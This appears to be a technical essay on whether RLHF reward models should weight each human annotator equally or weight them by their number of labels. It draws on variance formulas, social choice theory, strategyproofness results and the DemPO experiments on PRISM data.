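Equal weighting makes less efficient use of the labels, and one can work out by how much. Suppose the aim is to estimate a share, such as the proportion of annotators who prefer A to B, and each label carries an independent error with variance s². Annotator i's mean then has variance s²/N_i, and the equally weighted average of n such means has variance (s²/n²) · Σ 1/N_i. A plain average of M independent labels would have variance s²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

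M = n² / Σ_i (1/N_i)

If everyone gives the same number of labels, M equals the actual number of labels and equal weighting loses no precision. The loss comes from annotators with very few labels. Suppose 99 annotators give 100 labels each and one gives a single label. There are 9,901 labels, but the sum of 1/N_i is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, so the effective sample size is 10,000/1.99, or about 5,025. The single label contributes about half of the variance because it carries as much weight as another annotator's hundred.

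For an evenly split question, this raises the standard error of the estimated share from 0.50 to 0.71 percentage points. The increase is small in absolute terms because there are many labels. The same proportional increase would matter more in a small dataset.

Capping each annotator's influence recovers most of the lost effective sample size. If influence grows with the number of labels up to 10, the annotator with a single label gets a tenth of anybody else's weight, and the effective sample size rises to about 9,821. Sana and colleagues mention clipping their weights for the same reason. The cap gives up strict equality only for annotators with fewer than 10 labels.

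The formula does not account for memorisation by neural networks. Suppose a developer implements equal weighting by drawing an annotator first and then one of that annotator's labels, and trains for 9,901 draws on the data just described. The single label comes up about 99 times. A large model can memorise a text it sees that often, and the label then affects the reward for that text without generalising to other texts.

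### When one person's labels resemble each other

If people have stable tastes, an annotator's later labels partly repeat the earlier ones, but the calculation above counts every label as new information. An annotator who dislikes long answers will mark down one long answer after another, and the hundredth such label adds little to the first ninety-nine.

Let ρ be the correlation between any two labels from the same annotator, after subtracting the average opinion on each pair. The variance of that annotator's mean is then

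s² · [1 + (N_i − 1)ρ] / N_i

The most precise weighted average gives each mean a weight inversely proportional to its variance, so the minimum-variance weight is

α_i ∝ N_i / [1 + (N_i − 1)ρ]

The weight is N_i when ρ = 0, which is volume weighting, and 1 for every annotator when ρ = 1, which is equal weighting. The formula is exact for estimating a single average and approximate for a fitted reward function, but it shows how quickly the benefit of extra labels shrinks.

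| Labels from the annotator | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1 |

No annotator's weight can exceed 1/ρ times that of an annotator with one label. If the correlation ρ is only 0.1, an annotator who gives 1,000 labels should count barely more than one who gives 100.

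For the five annotators with 200 and 100 labels, a correlation of 0.1 gives w = 0.61, nearly the same as equal weighting, and B wins. The formula puts A first only if ρ is below about 0.01. So even a developer who cares only about precision, not fairness between people, would rarely choose volume weighting. In the example with 99 prolific annotators and one occasional one, equal weighting loses no precision if the correlation is perfect. The 9,901 labels are then equivalent to about 99 independent ones under volume weighting and 100 under equal weighting.

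The size of ρ in real preference data depends on whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from lasting differences between people. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts played a part in more than 75% of the disagreements they examined, and they attribute most disagreement to individual taste instead of error. This suggests that ρ is well above zero, but they did not measure it, because they classified the reasons for disagreement pair by pair and did not track individual annotators across pairs.

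### When the number of labels goes with the preference

The minimum-variance formula requires that how many labels people give be unrelated to what they prefer. If so, volume weighting and equal weighting estimate the same quantity and differ only in precision. Otherwise, they estimate different quantities, and more data won't make their estimates agree.

The gap has a simple form. Let p_i be the chance that annotator i prefers A to B. Then

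(share of A in the pooled labels) − (average of p_i over annotators) = Cov(N_i, p_i) / N̄

where Cov is the covariance across annotators and N̄ is the mean number of labels per person. In the running example with 200 and 100 labels, the covariance is 24 and the mean is 160. The gap is 0.15, which is exactly the distance between w = 0.75 and w = 0.60. With 600 annotators of the first kind and 400 of the second, the developer would have 160,000 labels and a very precise estimate, but it would still be an estimate of 75% for a view that 60% of the people hold. Any correlation ρ below 1 leaves part of this gap in place.

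Biostatisticians know the problem as informative cluster size, where a cluster is a group of measurements from one source. In the standard example, from dental research, people with severe gum disease lose teeth and so contribute fewer teeth to a study, and an average over all teeth makes the typical mouth look healthier than it is. *Within-Cluster Resampling* (Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg, 2001) proposed drawing one measurement at random from each cluster, analysing the resulting dataset, repeating this many times and averaging the results. *Marginal Analyses of Clustered Data When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Williamson, Datta and Satten, 2003) showed that a single analysis gives the same answer in large samples if each measurement is weighted by the inverse of its cluster's size. If annotators are the clusters and labels are the measurements, this method gives every annotator the same total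 weight.

Both weightings have legitimate uses. The pooled fit, which weights every label equally, is the right choice for predicting the next label from the same workforce, since busy annotators will probably supply most of the new labels too. Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on randomly held-out labels, which also gives busy annotators more influence. Unless developers reweight the test as well, the pooled fit will tend to score higher than a fit that weights annotators equally, even when the equal weighting represents the annotators better.

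Several ordinary steps in data processing tie the number of labels to the way a person judges:

- **Ties.** Kaufmann and colleagues ignore tied preferences in MultiPref, which make up 26% of the annotations after they removed overlong texts. An annotator who often sees no difference between two responses therefore ends up with fewer usable labels, and with less weight in a pooled fit.
- **Pairs made from scores.** Sana and colleagues work with people's numerical scores for several responses at once, and turn every two unequal scores into a comparison. A person who gives four responses four different scores produces six comparisons. A person who rates two of them good and two bad, without finer distinctions, produces four.
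- **Recruitment.** *Hotter and Colder* (2025) describes a project in which volunteers labelled Icelandic blog comments for sentiment, emotion and bias. Advertisements stressed the benefits of detecting hate speech and toxic behaviour online, and the researchers think that this framing helped to attract the relatively high number of labels in those categories.

The blog project did not collect preferences between chatbot responses, but in any volunteer effort, people who feel strongly about a subject would label more of it.

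Equal weighting corrects for these differences only among people who gave at least one label, so it does not correct for who joined. It also cannot help if annotators choose which prompts to judge and pick the ones on which their views are unusual. Whether a prolific annotator has earned extra influence through experience or effort is not a statistical question.

### How unevenly people label

How labels are spread across people matters more when annotators also decide what they are judging. When collecting the data behind HH-RLHF, Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Under volume weighting, the workers who gave the most labels therefore have the most say in what both words mean.

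The effective number of annotators, 1/Σ α_i², measures how concentrated the weight is. It equals n when all shares are the same and falls as they become unequal. If 20 people held 80% of the weight, the effective number could not exceed about 31, however many others took part. Suppose 60% of a large population prefers A to B and a developer draws 31 people from it at random. The share of the sample preferring A would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Chance alone could easily move w above two thirds or below one half, even if label counts were unrelated to preferences, so concentration is a separate problem from the systematic gap described above.

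The published figures for preference datasets are mostly averages.

| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels or comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, per Zhang and colleagues | 189 | 225 |
| MultiPref, per Kaufmann and colleagues | 227 | about 184 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | 75 |
| PRISM, as Sana and colleagues prepared it | 1,394 | about 41 |

The two counts for MultiPref differ, and it isn't clear why. The second average follows from 10,461 pairs with four labels each. Neither average shows how evenly the labels were spread across annotators. An average of 225 labels per person could mean that everyone gave 225 or that a few people gave thousands.

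The Icelandic project's 170 annotators gave an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was 27.5. The less active half therefore supplied no more than about 12% of the labels and would have little influence on a reward function fitted to the pooled data.

MultiPref also shows that a project's design can fix the weights of whole groups. Two of the four labels on each pair come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Experts therefore provide half the labels whether they make up a tenth of the annotators or most of them. Weighting all annotators equally would instead make the experts' weight match their share of the annotators, which may not be what the designers intended.

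OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open dataset for training chatbots, surveyed its contributors through an announcement on its Discord channel and received 270 answers, mostly from men. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) notes that active contributors were probably more likely to respond, so the survey probably overrepresents the busiest volunteers. This makes the respondents closer to the population that a pooled fit represents than the full list of contributors would be. But the survey asked about demographics, motivation and satisfaction, so it doesn't show how the labels were spread across contributors.

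### What developers disclose

Even less information is available about commercial data. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent releases of human preferences for training models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, usually through specialist data companies.

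Lambert's account of a typical data purchase suggests how annotators' weights come about. The data company delivers labels in weekly batches, over about six weeks in his example, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Data companies plan their workers' schedules weeks or months ahead. An annotator's share in the final fit may therefore depend on staffing, the week they worked and the developer's filters, even if nobody decides how much each person should count.

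Many applications also ask users to choose between two responses during ordinary use. Lambert says that companies vary in whether they train on these choices or only use them for evaluation. When companies train on the choices, volume weighting gives the heaviest users the most influence.

The choice between these weightings matters even more with AI judges. Developers increasingly have a language model compare responses instead of a person, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. If one AI judge supplies half of the labels, the pooled fit gives it half of the total weight, while equal weighting by annotator would count it as one among hundreds or thousands. Its labels probably also largely share the same errors and preferences, which under the minimum-variance formula is a reason to give it much less weight than its share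 of the labels.

Lambert's open questions for the field include who labels the data and how many people it takes to represent a given population. He adds that outsiders cannot check whether models behave as the instructions to annotators specified, because industrial work is closed. A company could answer part of the first question by publishing the distribution of labels per person, which would not reveal any prompts or names.

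Reweighting somebody else's data also requires an anonymous annotator identifier on every label. Public datasets often lack even the individual labels. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were available only with the labels on each pair already combined until Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual labels. HelpSteer2's creators had also removed the pairs with high disagreement, where the choice of weights matters most.

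## Arguments for equal weight and for volume weight

Whether each annotator or each label should count the same depends on why annotators' judgements should count at all. Arguments for weighting annotators equally come from democratic theory, while arguments for weighting them by the number of labels they provide come from statistics and from the idea that heavy users have more at stake.

### Anonymity and political equality

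The democratic argument has four steps:

1. When annotators want different things and no fact settles who is right, fitting one reward to their labels is a collective decision.
2. A collective decision should give all participants the same influence unless there is a good reason not to.
3. Having given more labels is not a good reason, because the number mostly depends on working hours or free time.
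4. So each annotator's labels together should carry the same weight.

The equality in the second step corresponds to a condition in social choice theory called anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same whenever two voters exchange votes. Volume weighting violates anonymity among annotators. In the running example, A gets the highest reward when the three people who rank it first give 200 labels each and the other two give 100 each. If one of the three exchanges opinions with one of the two and both keep their label counts, three people still favour A, but they now give only 500 of the 800 labels. This is less than the two thirds that A needs, so B wins.

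*A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) proves that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. One is anonymity, which means that only the vote totals matter. The others are that the rule always gives a result (a win for either option or a tie), that it treats the two options alike, and that one more vote for an option breaks a tie in its favour and never takes away its win. The proof starts with equal totals. Exchanging the options' names leaves these totals unchanged, so the result must be a tie. Any majority can be reached from a tie by moving voters towards one option, and the first such move makes that option win.

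The theorem supports equal weighting less than it seems to, because it assumes anonymity without justifying it and doesn't specify who the voters are. If each label counts as a voter, volume weighting also satisfies anonymity. Conitzer and colleagues point out that anonymity rules out any weighted voting, but leave open whether this democratic norm suits AI feedback, where some evaluators have more experience and some copy others. The argument therefore depends on its second step, a claim about political equality that no theorem establishes.

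One objection to equal weight is that hired annotators are a sample, not an electorate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors does not express society's preferences. Giving each annotator equal weight does not ensure equal weight for the people affected. Suppose 60% of the public holds one view and 40% the opposite, but only 20 of 100 annotators hold the first. Equal weighting gives the first view 20% of the weight. If those 20 people happened to give 600 labels each and the other 80 gave 100 each, volume weighting would give it 60%, matching its share of the public.

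A defender can reply that the match in this example was luck, and that the remedy is a better sample. If the developer draws annotators at random from the people affected, each annotator represents the same number of people, so weighting annotators equally also weights the people affected equally. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) similarly suggests that a lone annotator has no authority, but that a random or representative group might have some, provided the developer also agrees to be bound by it. The reply succeeds, but it limits the argument for equal weights to representative samples. For any other sample, political equality supports whatever weights correct the imbalance.

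Another objection is that equal weights give unstable judgements as much influence as stable ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, the least consistent annotators were systematically more permissive than the most consistent. Using only the most consistent annotators reversed the majority label on 17 prompts. But elections do not discount voters who change their minds, and a developer should hesitate to discount inconsistent annotators, because removing them here would also have removed a disproportionate number of permissive ones.

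### Labels as evidence

The statistical argument starts from a different picture of what annotators do:

1. One response really is better, and each label is a noisy sign of which one.
2. More evidence should count for more.
3. An annotator with 200 labels has supplied more evidence than one with 100, and so should have more weight.

The Condorcet jury theorem makes the second premise precise. Suppose an odd number of judges choose between two options, each judge is right with the same probability p above one half, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of judges and approaches one. At p = 0.6, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. The theorem also doesn't apply if judges copy each other, because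 their errors are then not independent, and five copies of one opinion are no more reliable than the original.

The third premise does not follow, because the jury theorem concerns many judges answering one question. An annotator who labels 200 pairs usually answers 200 different questions once each. The weight of their label on any one pair should depend on how often they are right about such pairs.

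Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better response before anyone votes. Let annotator i be right with probability p_i, independently of the others, and let s_i be 1 if that annotator picks A and −1 if the annotator picks B. Each label for A multiplies the odds that A is better by p_i/(1 − p_i), and each label for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms gives

log[P(A is better | labels) / P(B is better | labels)] = Σ_i s_i · log(p_i/(1 − p_i))

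A is more likely to be right when this sum is positive, and B when it is negative. The optimal weight of a label is therefore log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy of the person who gave it.

Suppose a pharmacist and four other annotators compare two answers about a medicine's dose. The pharmacist is right 90% of the time, and the others are each right 60% of the time. The pharmacist's weight is log 9, or 2.20, and each of the others has a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. The four smaller weights add up to 1.62, so the best rule always follows the pharmacist and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 79% of the time.

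If everyone is equally accurate and all errors are independent, the formula gives every label the same weight, so the argument from evidence supports volume weighting in that case. Its defenders can add that practice may make prolific annotators more accurate, but working quickly can make them less accurate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models annotators who judge some pairs carefully and label the rest at random. Suppose a careful judgement is right 90% of the time. Someone who is careful with only half the pairs is then right 70% of the time, and the formula gives each of their labels a weight of 0.85. If this doubles their output from 100 labels to 200, their labels have a total weight of 169, against 220 for a colleague who took care over all 100. The hasty annotator should therefore have about three quarters of the colleague's influence, but volume weighting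 gives them twice as much as the colleague.

Accuracy weights make sense only when there is a correct answer. Without one, p has no meaning, and estimating it anyway can do harm. Suppose the developer in the running example treats the majority's choice on each pair as correct. The two annotators who rank B over C over A agree with the majority only about B and C, so their estimated accuracy is one third. Each gets a weight of log(1/2), or −0.69, and because this is negative, their labels would count in favour of whatever they reject.

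A developer can avoid this mistake by measuring accuracy on test questions with known answers, which works for facts such as doses and dates. Liu and colleagues note that preference labels typically have no true answer, and propose checking annotators for self-consistency instead. This check can expose random labelling, but it cannot rank people with settled and opposite views. It would not separate the five annotators in the running example, because all of them are perfectly consistent.

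### Stakes

Someone who accepts that the question is political can still defend volume weighting by denying that equal influence is fair. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. If heavy users of a chatbot have more at stake in its behaviour and also give more labels, volume weighting gives the most influence to the people with the most at stake.

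The last premise fails for hired annotators. The number of labels they give depends on their shifts, their pay and the data company's staffing, and many of them may never use the finished product. The premise is more plausible for users who choose between two responses during ordinary use, but even then the number of labels is the number of conversations multiplied by the rate at which the user answers such requests. A user with more free time or patience can therefore easily outweigh someone who uses the product more. For example, a user with 1,000 conversations who answers 1% of the time gives 10 labels, while a user with 100 conversations who answers 20% of the time gives 20 and so counts twice as much.

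It is also doubtful that heavy users have more at stake. A person who asks one question about a child's medicine may have more at stake than someone who asks hundreds about films. Some people affected by the system give no labels at all, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer screens with it. A defender could reply that use is the best available proxy because nobody can measure stakes directly. This reply has some force within a single subject, since someone who programs with a chatbot every day probably has more at stake in how it writes code than an occasional user. But the argument from stakes applies to each decision separately, so giving thousands of labels on code would not entitle someone to extra influence over medical or political answers. Fitting one reward function to the pooled labels does not keep those subjects separate. A developer who accepts the argument would do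 better to weight people by their use of the system in each subject than by their label counts.

### Flooding and splitting accounts

Annotators can also manipulate both schemes to gain influence. Under volume weighting, an annotator can submit more labels. Equal weighting prevents this, but an annotator can still gain influence by opening extra accounts. In the running example, B wins when all five annotators count equally. If one of A's supporters splits the same labels among three accounts, A's side holds five of the seven accounts, or 71%, and A wins.

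Only one family of weights gives people no reason either to split an account or to share one. Let f(N) be the weight of an account with N labels. Someone with a + b labels can keep them in one account, with weight f(a + b), or split them into two, with total weight f(a) + f(b). The rule is neutral to splitting and merging if

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all whole numbers a and b of at least one

Setting b = 1 gives f(2) = 2f(1), then f(3) = 3f(1), and in general f(N) = N · f(1). The weight must therefore be proportional to the number of labels, which is volume weighting. Under any other rule, f(a + b) differs from f(a) + f(b) for some a and b. If f(a) + f(b) is larger, a person gains by splitting an account, and if f(a + b) is larger, two like-minded people gain by sharing one.

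| Weight of an account with N labels | 100 labels in one account | The same labels in ten equal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weighting) | 1 | 10 |
| N, up to a cap of 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Minimum-variance weight at a correlation of 0.1 | 9.2 | 52.6 |
| N (volume weighting) | 100 | 100 |
| N² | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Volume weighting gives people no advantage for splitting their labels across accounts, but it rewards flooding. If f(n) is the weight of an account with n labels, removing the advantage of splitting requires f(a + b) to be at least f(a) + f(b), which implies that f(N) is at least N · f(1). Weight then grows at least in proportion to the number of labels, so flooding increases a person's influence. No rule based only on label counts can discourage both splitting and flooding, so a developer who wants anything other than volume weighting needs to know which accounts belong to the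 same person.

A voting rule is strongly false-name-proof if nobody ever benefits from casting several votes, even if those votes differ. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reports that, when voters may have any preferences, the only such rules are constant ones, which give the same result whatever the votes.

How much this matters depends on who labels. Conitzer and colleagues contrast voting over the internet, where multiple accounts are a concern, with a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. Hired annotators are closer to the faculty meeting. Their employer can use payroll records to match accounts to people, and can assign the pairs and limit how many each person labels. A developer has neither safeguard with anonymous users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible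 for them, and proposes filtering and weighting their labels instead.

### Annotators who misreport

People with verified identities can still misreport their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest score produces an average of 5, but a score of 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to what the evaluator wants. The median would be 6 either way, so the evaluator could not change it by lying.

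Annotators also have an incentive to misreport their preferences when a developer learns each annotator's reward separately and picks the response with the highest average. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features. The first annotator values only the first feature, and the second values only the second. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). With honest labels, a wins by a total of 1 to 3/4. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as he likes the first, a's total falls to 1/2 and b wins. His utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other annotator's falls from 1/2 to zero. The two annotators had equal weight, so equal weighting doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation.

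A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

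They therefore settle for a method that limits how much annotators can gain by lying. It fits a reward to each annotator's labels, takes the median of each feature's weight across annotators, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious estimate of that median. The maximum gain from lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels per annotator. With enough annotators and labels, the policy approaches the one with the highest average utility. These guarantees require linear rewards and policies that can vary each feature independently. The method also requires verified identities, because the median counts each account once. If the two minority annotators in the running example opened four accounts between them, they would control every median.

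In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable result for the ordinary pooled fit. They assume that the finished model faces the same mix of two-way choices as the annotators did, and picks each option with the probability that the fitted rewards predict. On average, everyone then fares as if the model answered each query by picking one annotator at random and copying that person's label. If annotators always pick the response they prefer, nobody gains by lying.

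This is compatible with the finding that A's three supporters can make A win by falsely ranking B below C, because the two results assume different uses of the rewards. Suppose the model draws two of the three responses at random and chooses between them with the predicted probabilities. With honest labels, it answers A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%. After the lie, A stays at 40%, B falls to 27% and C rises to 33%, so the supporters have only shifted probability from their second choice to their last. The lie helps them when training concentrates the policy on the response with the highest reward, as it does at a small β.

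Annotators also have a reason to exaggerate under the assumptions that Wojtowicz and colleagues make. An annotator who mildly prefers A and would honestly pick it 55% of the time gains by picking it every time. The result also treats each annotator's chance of selection as fixed in advance. When every annotator labels the same mix of queries, that chance is the annotator's share of the labels, so an annotator can still gain influence by flooding the dataset with labels.

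Drawing annotators at random can also do arbitrarily badly on welfare when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, the situation that worries defenders of the argument from stakes. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for such losses in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They found only limited losses in all four datasets, because none contained such lopsided preferences.

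### What the annotators are for

The arguments for different weights conflict partly because they rest on different views of the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, like a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer. Coyne draws conclusions about how to select, instruct and check annotators, but the distinction also matters for how to weight them.

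Some comparisons are factual, such as when two responses give different doses of a medicine. The annotators' labels are then evidence about the correct answer, so the pharmacist's label should outweigh those of the other four, whether the pharmacist has given ten labels or a thousand. Volume weighting and equal weighting would each achieve this only by accident.

In a stylistic comparison, one response might sound excited and the other neutral. Coyne argues that the company may decide for itself which it prefers, since nobody else has a claim on the tone of its product. The annotators then judge on the company's behalf, and the "correct" answer is the one the company would give. An annotator who matches the company's choice 95% of the time should get a weight of 2.94 per label, and one who matches it 80% of the time should get 1.39. Volume weighting is harmless among equally faithful annotators,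 because a person who gives more labels is only doing more of the same job. The InstructGPT team worked largely in this way. They described the model as aligned to their own preferences and, when selecting annotators, looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements.

In the moral comparison, the five annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a mildly risky question in full (A) or in part (B). Reasonable people differ about how far to protect adults from their own choices. If the developer wants the annotators' decision to have authority, it should draw them at random from the people affected and weight them equally. Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers could instead treat the labels as evidence of those answers, but would need a way to measure moral accuracy that does not assume the answer. The developer could also impose its own view. Coyne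 thinks this keeps responsibility clear but risks paternalism.

Equal weighting is therefore easiest to defend when annotators represent other people, and volume weighting when they are interchangeable. Developers often don't specify which role annotators have. Coyne observes that an instruction to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not tell annotators whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Annotators may then judge the same pair by different standards, and no choice of weights can correct for this afterwards. He recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, each with its own annotators and instructions. A developer would still have to decide how much accuracy, tone and caution each contribute to the final reward, and Coyne acknowledges that this decision raises the same question about the annotators' role.

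## Methods and experiments that reweight annotators

Few experiments measure how much annotators' weights change a trained model. Sana and colleagues report the most detailed one, which tests a method they call Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO). They weight annotators so that the group resembles the US adult population, then check whether the trained models fit principles chosen by a separate sample of Americans.

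### Democratic Preference Optimization

The labels come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. Its participants talked with language models and scored several responses at each turn on a scale up to 100. PRISM also records each participant's demographics and an anonymous identifier, which public preference datasets rarely do. Sana and colleagues compare only responses from the same turn, because a score of 70 may mean different things in different conversations.

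Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lottery, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The method has three steps:

1. Set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, so that each category's share is within a tenth of its share of US adults.
2. Consider every panel of 145 annotators that meets all the quotas. No larger panel could meet them.
3. Choose a lottery over these panels that makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

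Each annotator i then has a known probability π_i of being selected, and these probabilities add up to the panel size k. Annotators who match on all seven attributes have the same probability.

The "hard panel" is one panel drawn from the lottery. The developer trains only on its members' labels and gives each member the same total weight. The "soft panel" keeps everyone's labels and gives annotator i a share π_i/k of the total weight. Both schemes divide each annotator's weight by their number of labels, as equal weighting does.

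A simple identity links the two. If L_i is annotator i's mean loss and S is the panel, then

average over panels of (1/k) Σ_{i in S} L_i = (1/k) Σ_i π_i · L_i

The left side is the hard panel's expected loss and the right side is the soft panel's loss. They are equal because annotator i sits on a fraction π_i of the panels and contributes L_i/k to each.

A hard panel and a soft panel with the same average loss can still produce different models. Suppose a developer forms a hard panel by drawing two of the five annotators in the running example at random. Both members favour A in three of the ten possible panels, so A wins in those three and B wins in the other seven. The soft panel gives all five annotators the same weight, so w is 0.6 and B always wins.

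### Results for three model sizes

Sana and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They started from base models, which had not been trained on human preferences, and trained every version for 3,538 steps. Besides the versions for the two panels, they trained one on all the labels without weights and another on a subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the US.

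The test used a "constitution" of 75 clauses from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers shuffled each time. The table gives the results for the largest models. The average Borda score is the average number of the four other answers that a model's answer beat.

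| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Average Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All labels, no weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the soft panel beat the unweighted baseline 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the hard panel beat it 61.8% of the time (60.2% to 63.4%). The order was the same at all three model sizes. The soft panel's lead in Borda score grew from 0.038 in the smallest model to 0.076 in the largest.

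The soft panel's 52% win rate is only a small advantage. The judge also preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, so even a modest difference in length could explain part of the two-point lead.

The hard panel's lead is larger, but representation may not be the cause. The soft panel is meant to match the average of all possible hard panels, so if demographic weights explained the improvement, the two should perform about equally well. They also differ in how often training repeated each comparison. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so comparisons in smaller datasets came up more often. Each came up about 20 times for the hard panel and 12 times for PRISM's US subset, compared with twice for the full dataset. The US subset also beat the soft panel.

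Sana and colleagues noticed that the small datasets changed the models' parameters more, so they repeated those two runs with fewer steps. The ranking stayed the same, but each of the hard panel's comparisons still appeared about 12 times during training. A model trained on 145 people drawn without quotas would help separate the effect of representation from the effect of a small, repeated dataset, but none of the five models was trained this way.

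The researchers also drew only one hard panel. Their intervals reflect variation between questions and between the judge's rankings, but not the variation from drawing different panels. Although the panel's demographics roughly match those of US adults, only 56 of its 145 members took part from the US.

### The missing comparison

Unlike the unweighted baseline, the soft panel both adds demographic weights and divides by label counts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of equal weighting. Separating the two changes takes four models, and Sana and colleagues trained only two of them. Each cell below gives the weight of a single label, up to a constant.

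| | Without division by label count | With division by label count |
|---|---|---|
| No demographic weights | 1 (the baseline) | 1/N_i (missing) |
| Demographic weights | π_i (missing) | π_i/N_i (the soft panel) |

Comparing the two cells in the top row would isolate the effect of equal weighting. Both models should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same labels for the same number of steps, and the developer should repeat the training with several random seeds. The developer should then test both models on new labels twice, once counting each label equally and once counting each person equally, because each method has an advantage on the test that matches its own weights.

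The result would also depend on the dataset, because the two weightings have different targets only when label counts are related to preferences. A developer can create such a relationship by taking two groups with different views and equal label counts, then deleting half of one group's labels at random. If equal weighting works as intended, a model trained on the reduced data with equal weights should behave like one trained on the full data, while a pooled fit should shift towards the views of the group that kept all its labels.

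A brief literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares equal weighting with volume weighting and changes nothing else. The closest are two baselines in *BA-DPO* (2026), which adjust annotators' weights during training on MultiPref but don't test the effect of label counts. One moves weight towards the annotator with the highest current loss, much as a max-min objective would, and the other moves weight away from that annotator. Because a high loss can mean either carelessness or an unusual view, the first method amplifies both and the second suppresses both.

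### A reward for each annotator, then a vote

A developer can fit a separate reward function to each annotator instead of adjusting weights in one loss. The idea goes back to a 2018 paper by Noothigattu and colleagues on automating ethical decisions. For each new prompt, the system generates several responses, each reward function ranks them, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Each annotator's ranking counts as one ballot, however many labels they gave. The developer also has to choose the voting rule explicitly. With the five ballots in the running example, B wins under the Borda count and A under majority rule.

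The difficulty is that most annotators give too few labels to determine a reward function. Developers therefore use regularisation, a penalty that pulls each person's estimate towards a common one. Each label adds a term to the loss that favours the annotator's own estimate, while the penalty stays the same size, so the penalty matters most for people with few labels. When the loss is a squared error, the result is

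fitted reward = ω · (annotator's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (common estimate)

Here ω is the minimum-variance weight given earlier, multiplied by the correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.1, ω is 0.10 after one label, 0.53 after 10 and 0.92 after 100.

This makes the vote depend on label counts, which it was supposed to ignore. Suppose the three annotators who favour A have rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, and give 100 labels each. The other two have rewards of −1, 1 and 0, and give 10 labels each. Suppose also that each person's estimated rewards are exactly right before shrinkage. The table shows how shrinkage changes the estimates for each group.

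| How the developer averages the common estimate | Fitted rewards of the two for A, B, C | Their ballots | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each label counts equally | −0.11, 0.56, −0.44 | B, A, C | A |
| Each annotator counts equally | −0.43, 0.72, −0.28 | B, C, A | B |

In the first row, the 300 labels from A's supporters dominate the common estimate, which lifts A above C on the other two ballots, so A wins although everyone has one vote. Averaging over people prevents this here, but not if the other two annotators have only five labels each, because shrinkage then puts A above C on their ballots with either average. A developer who wants equal votes should therefore average over people and set a minimum number of labels per person.

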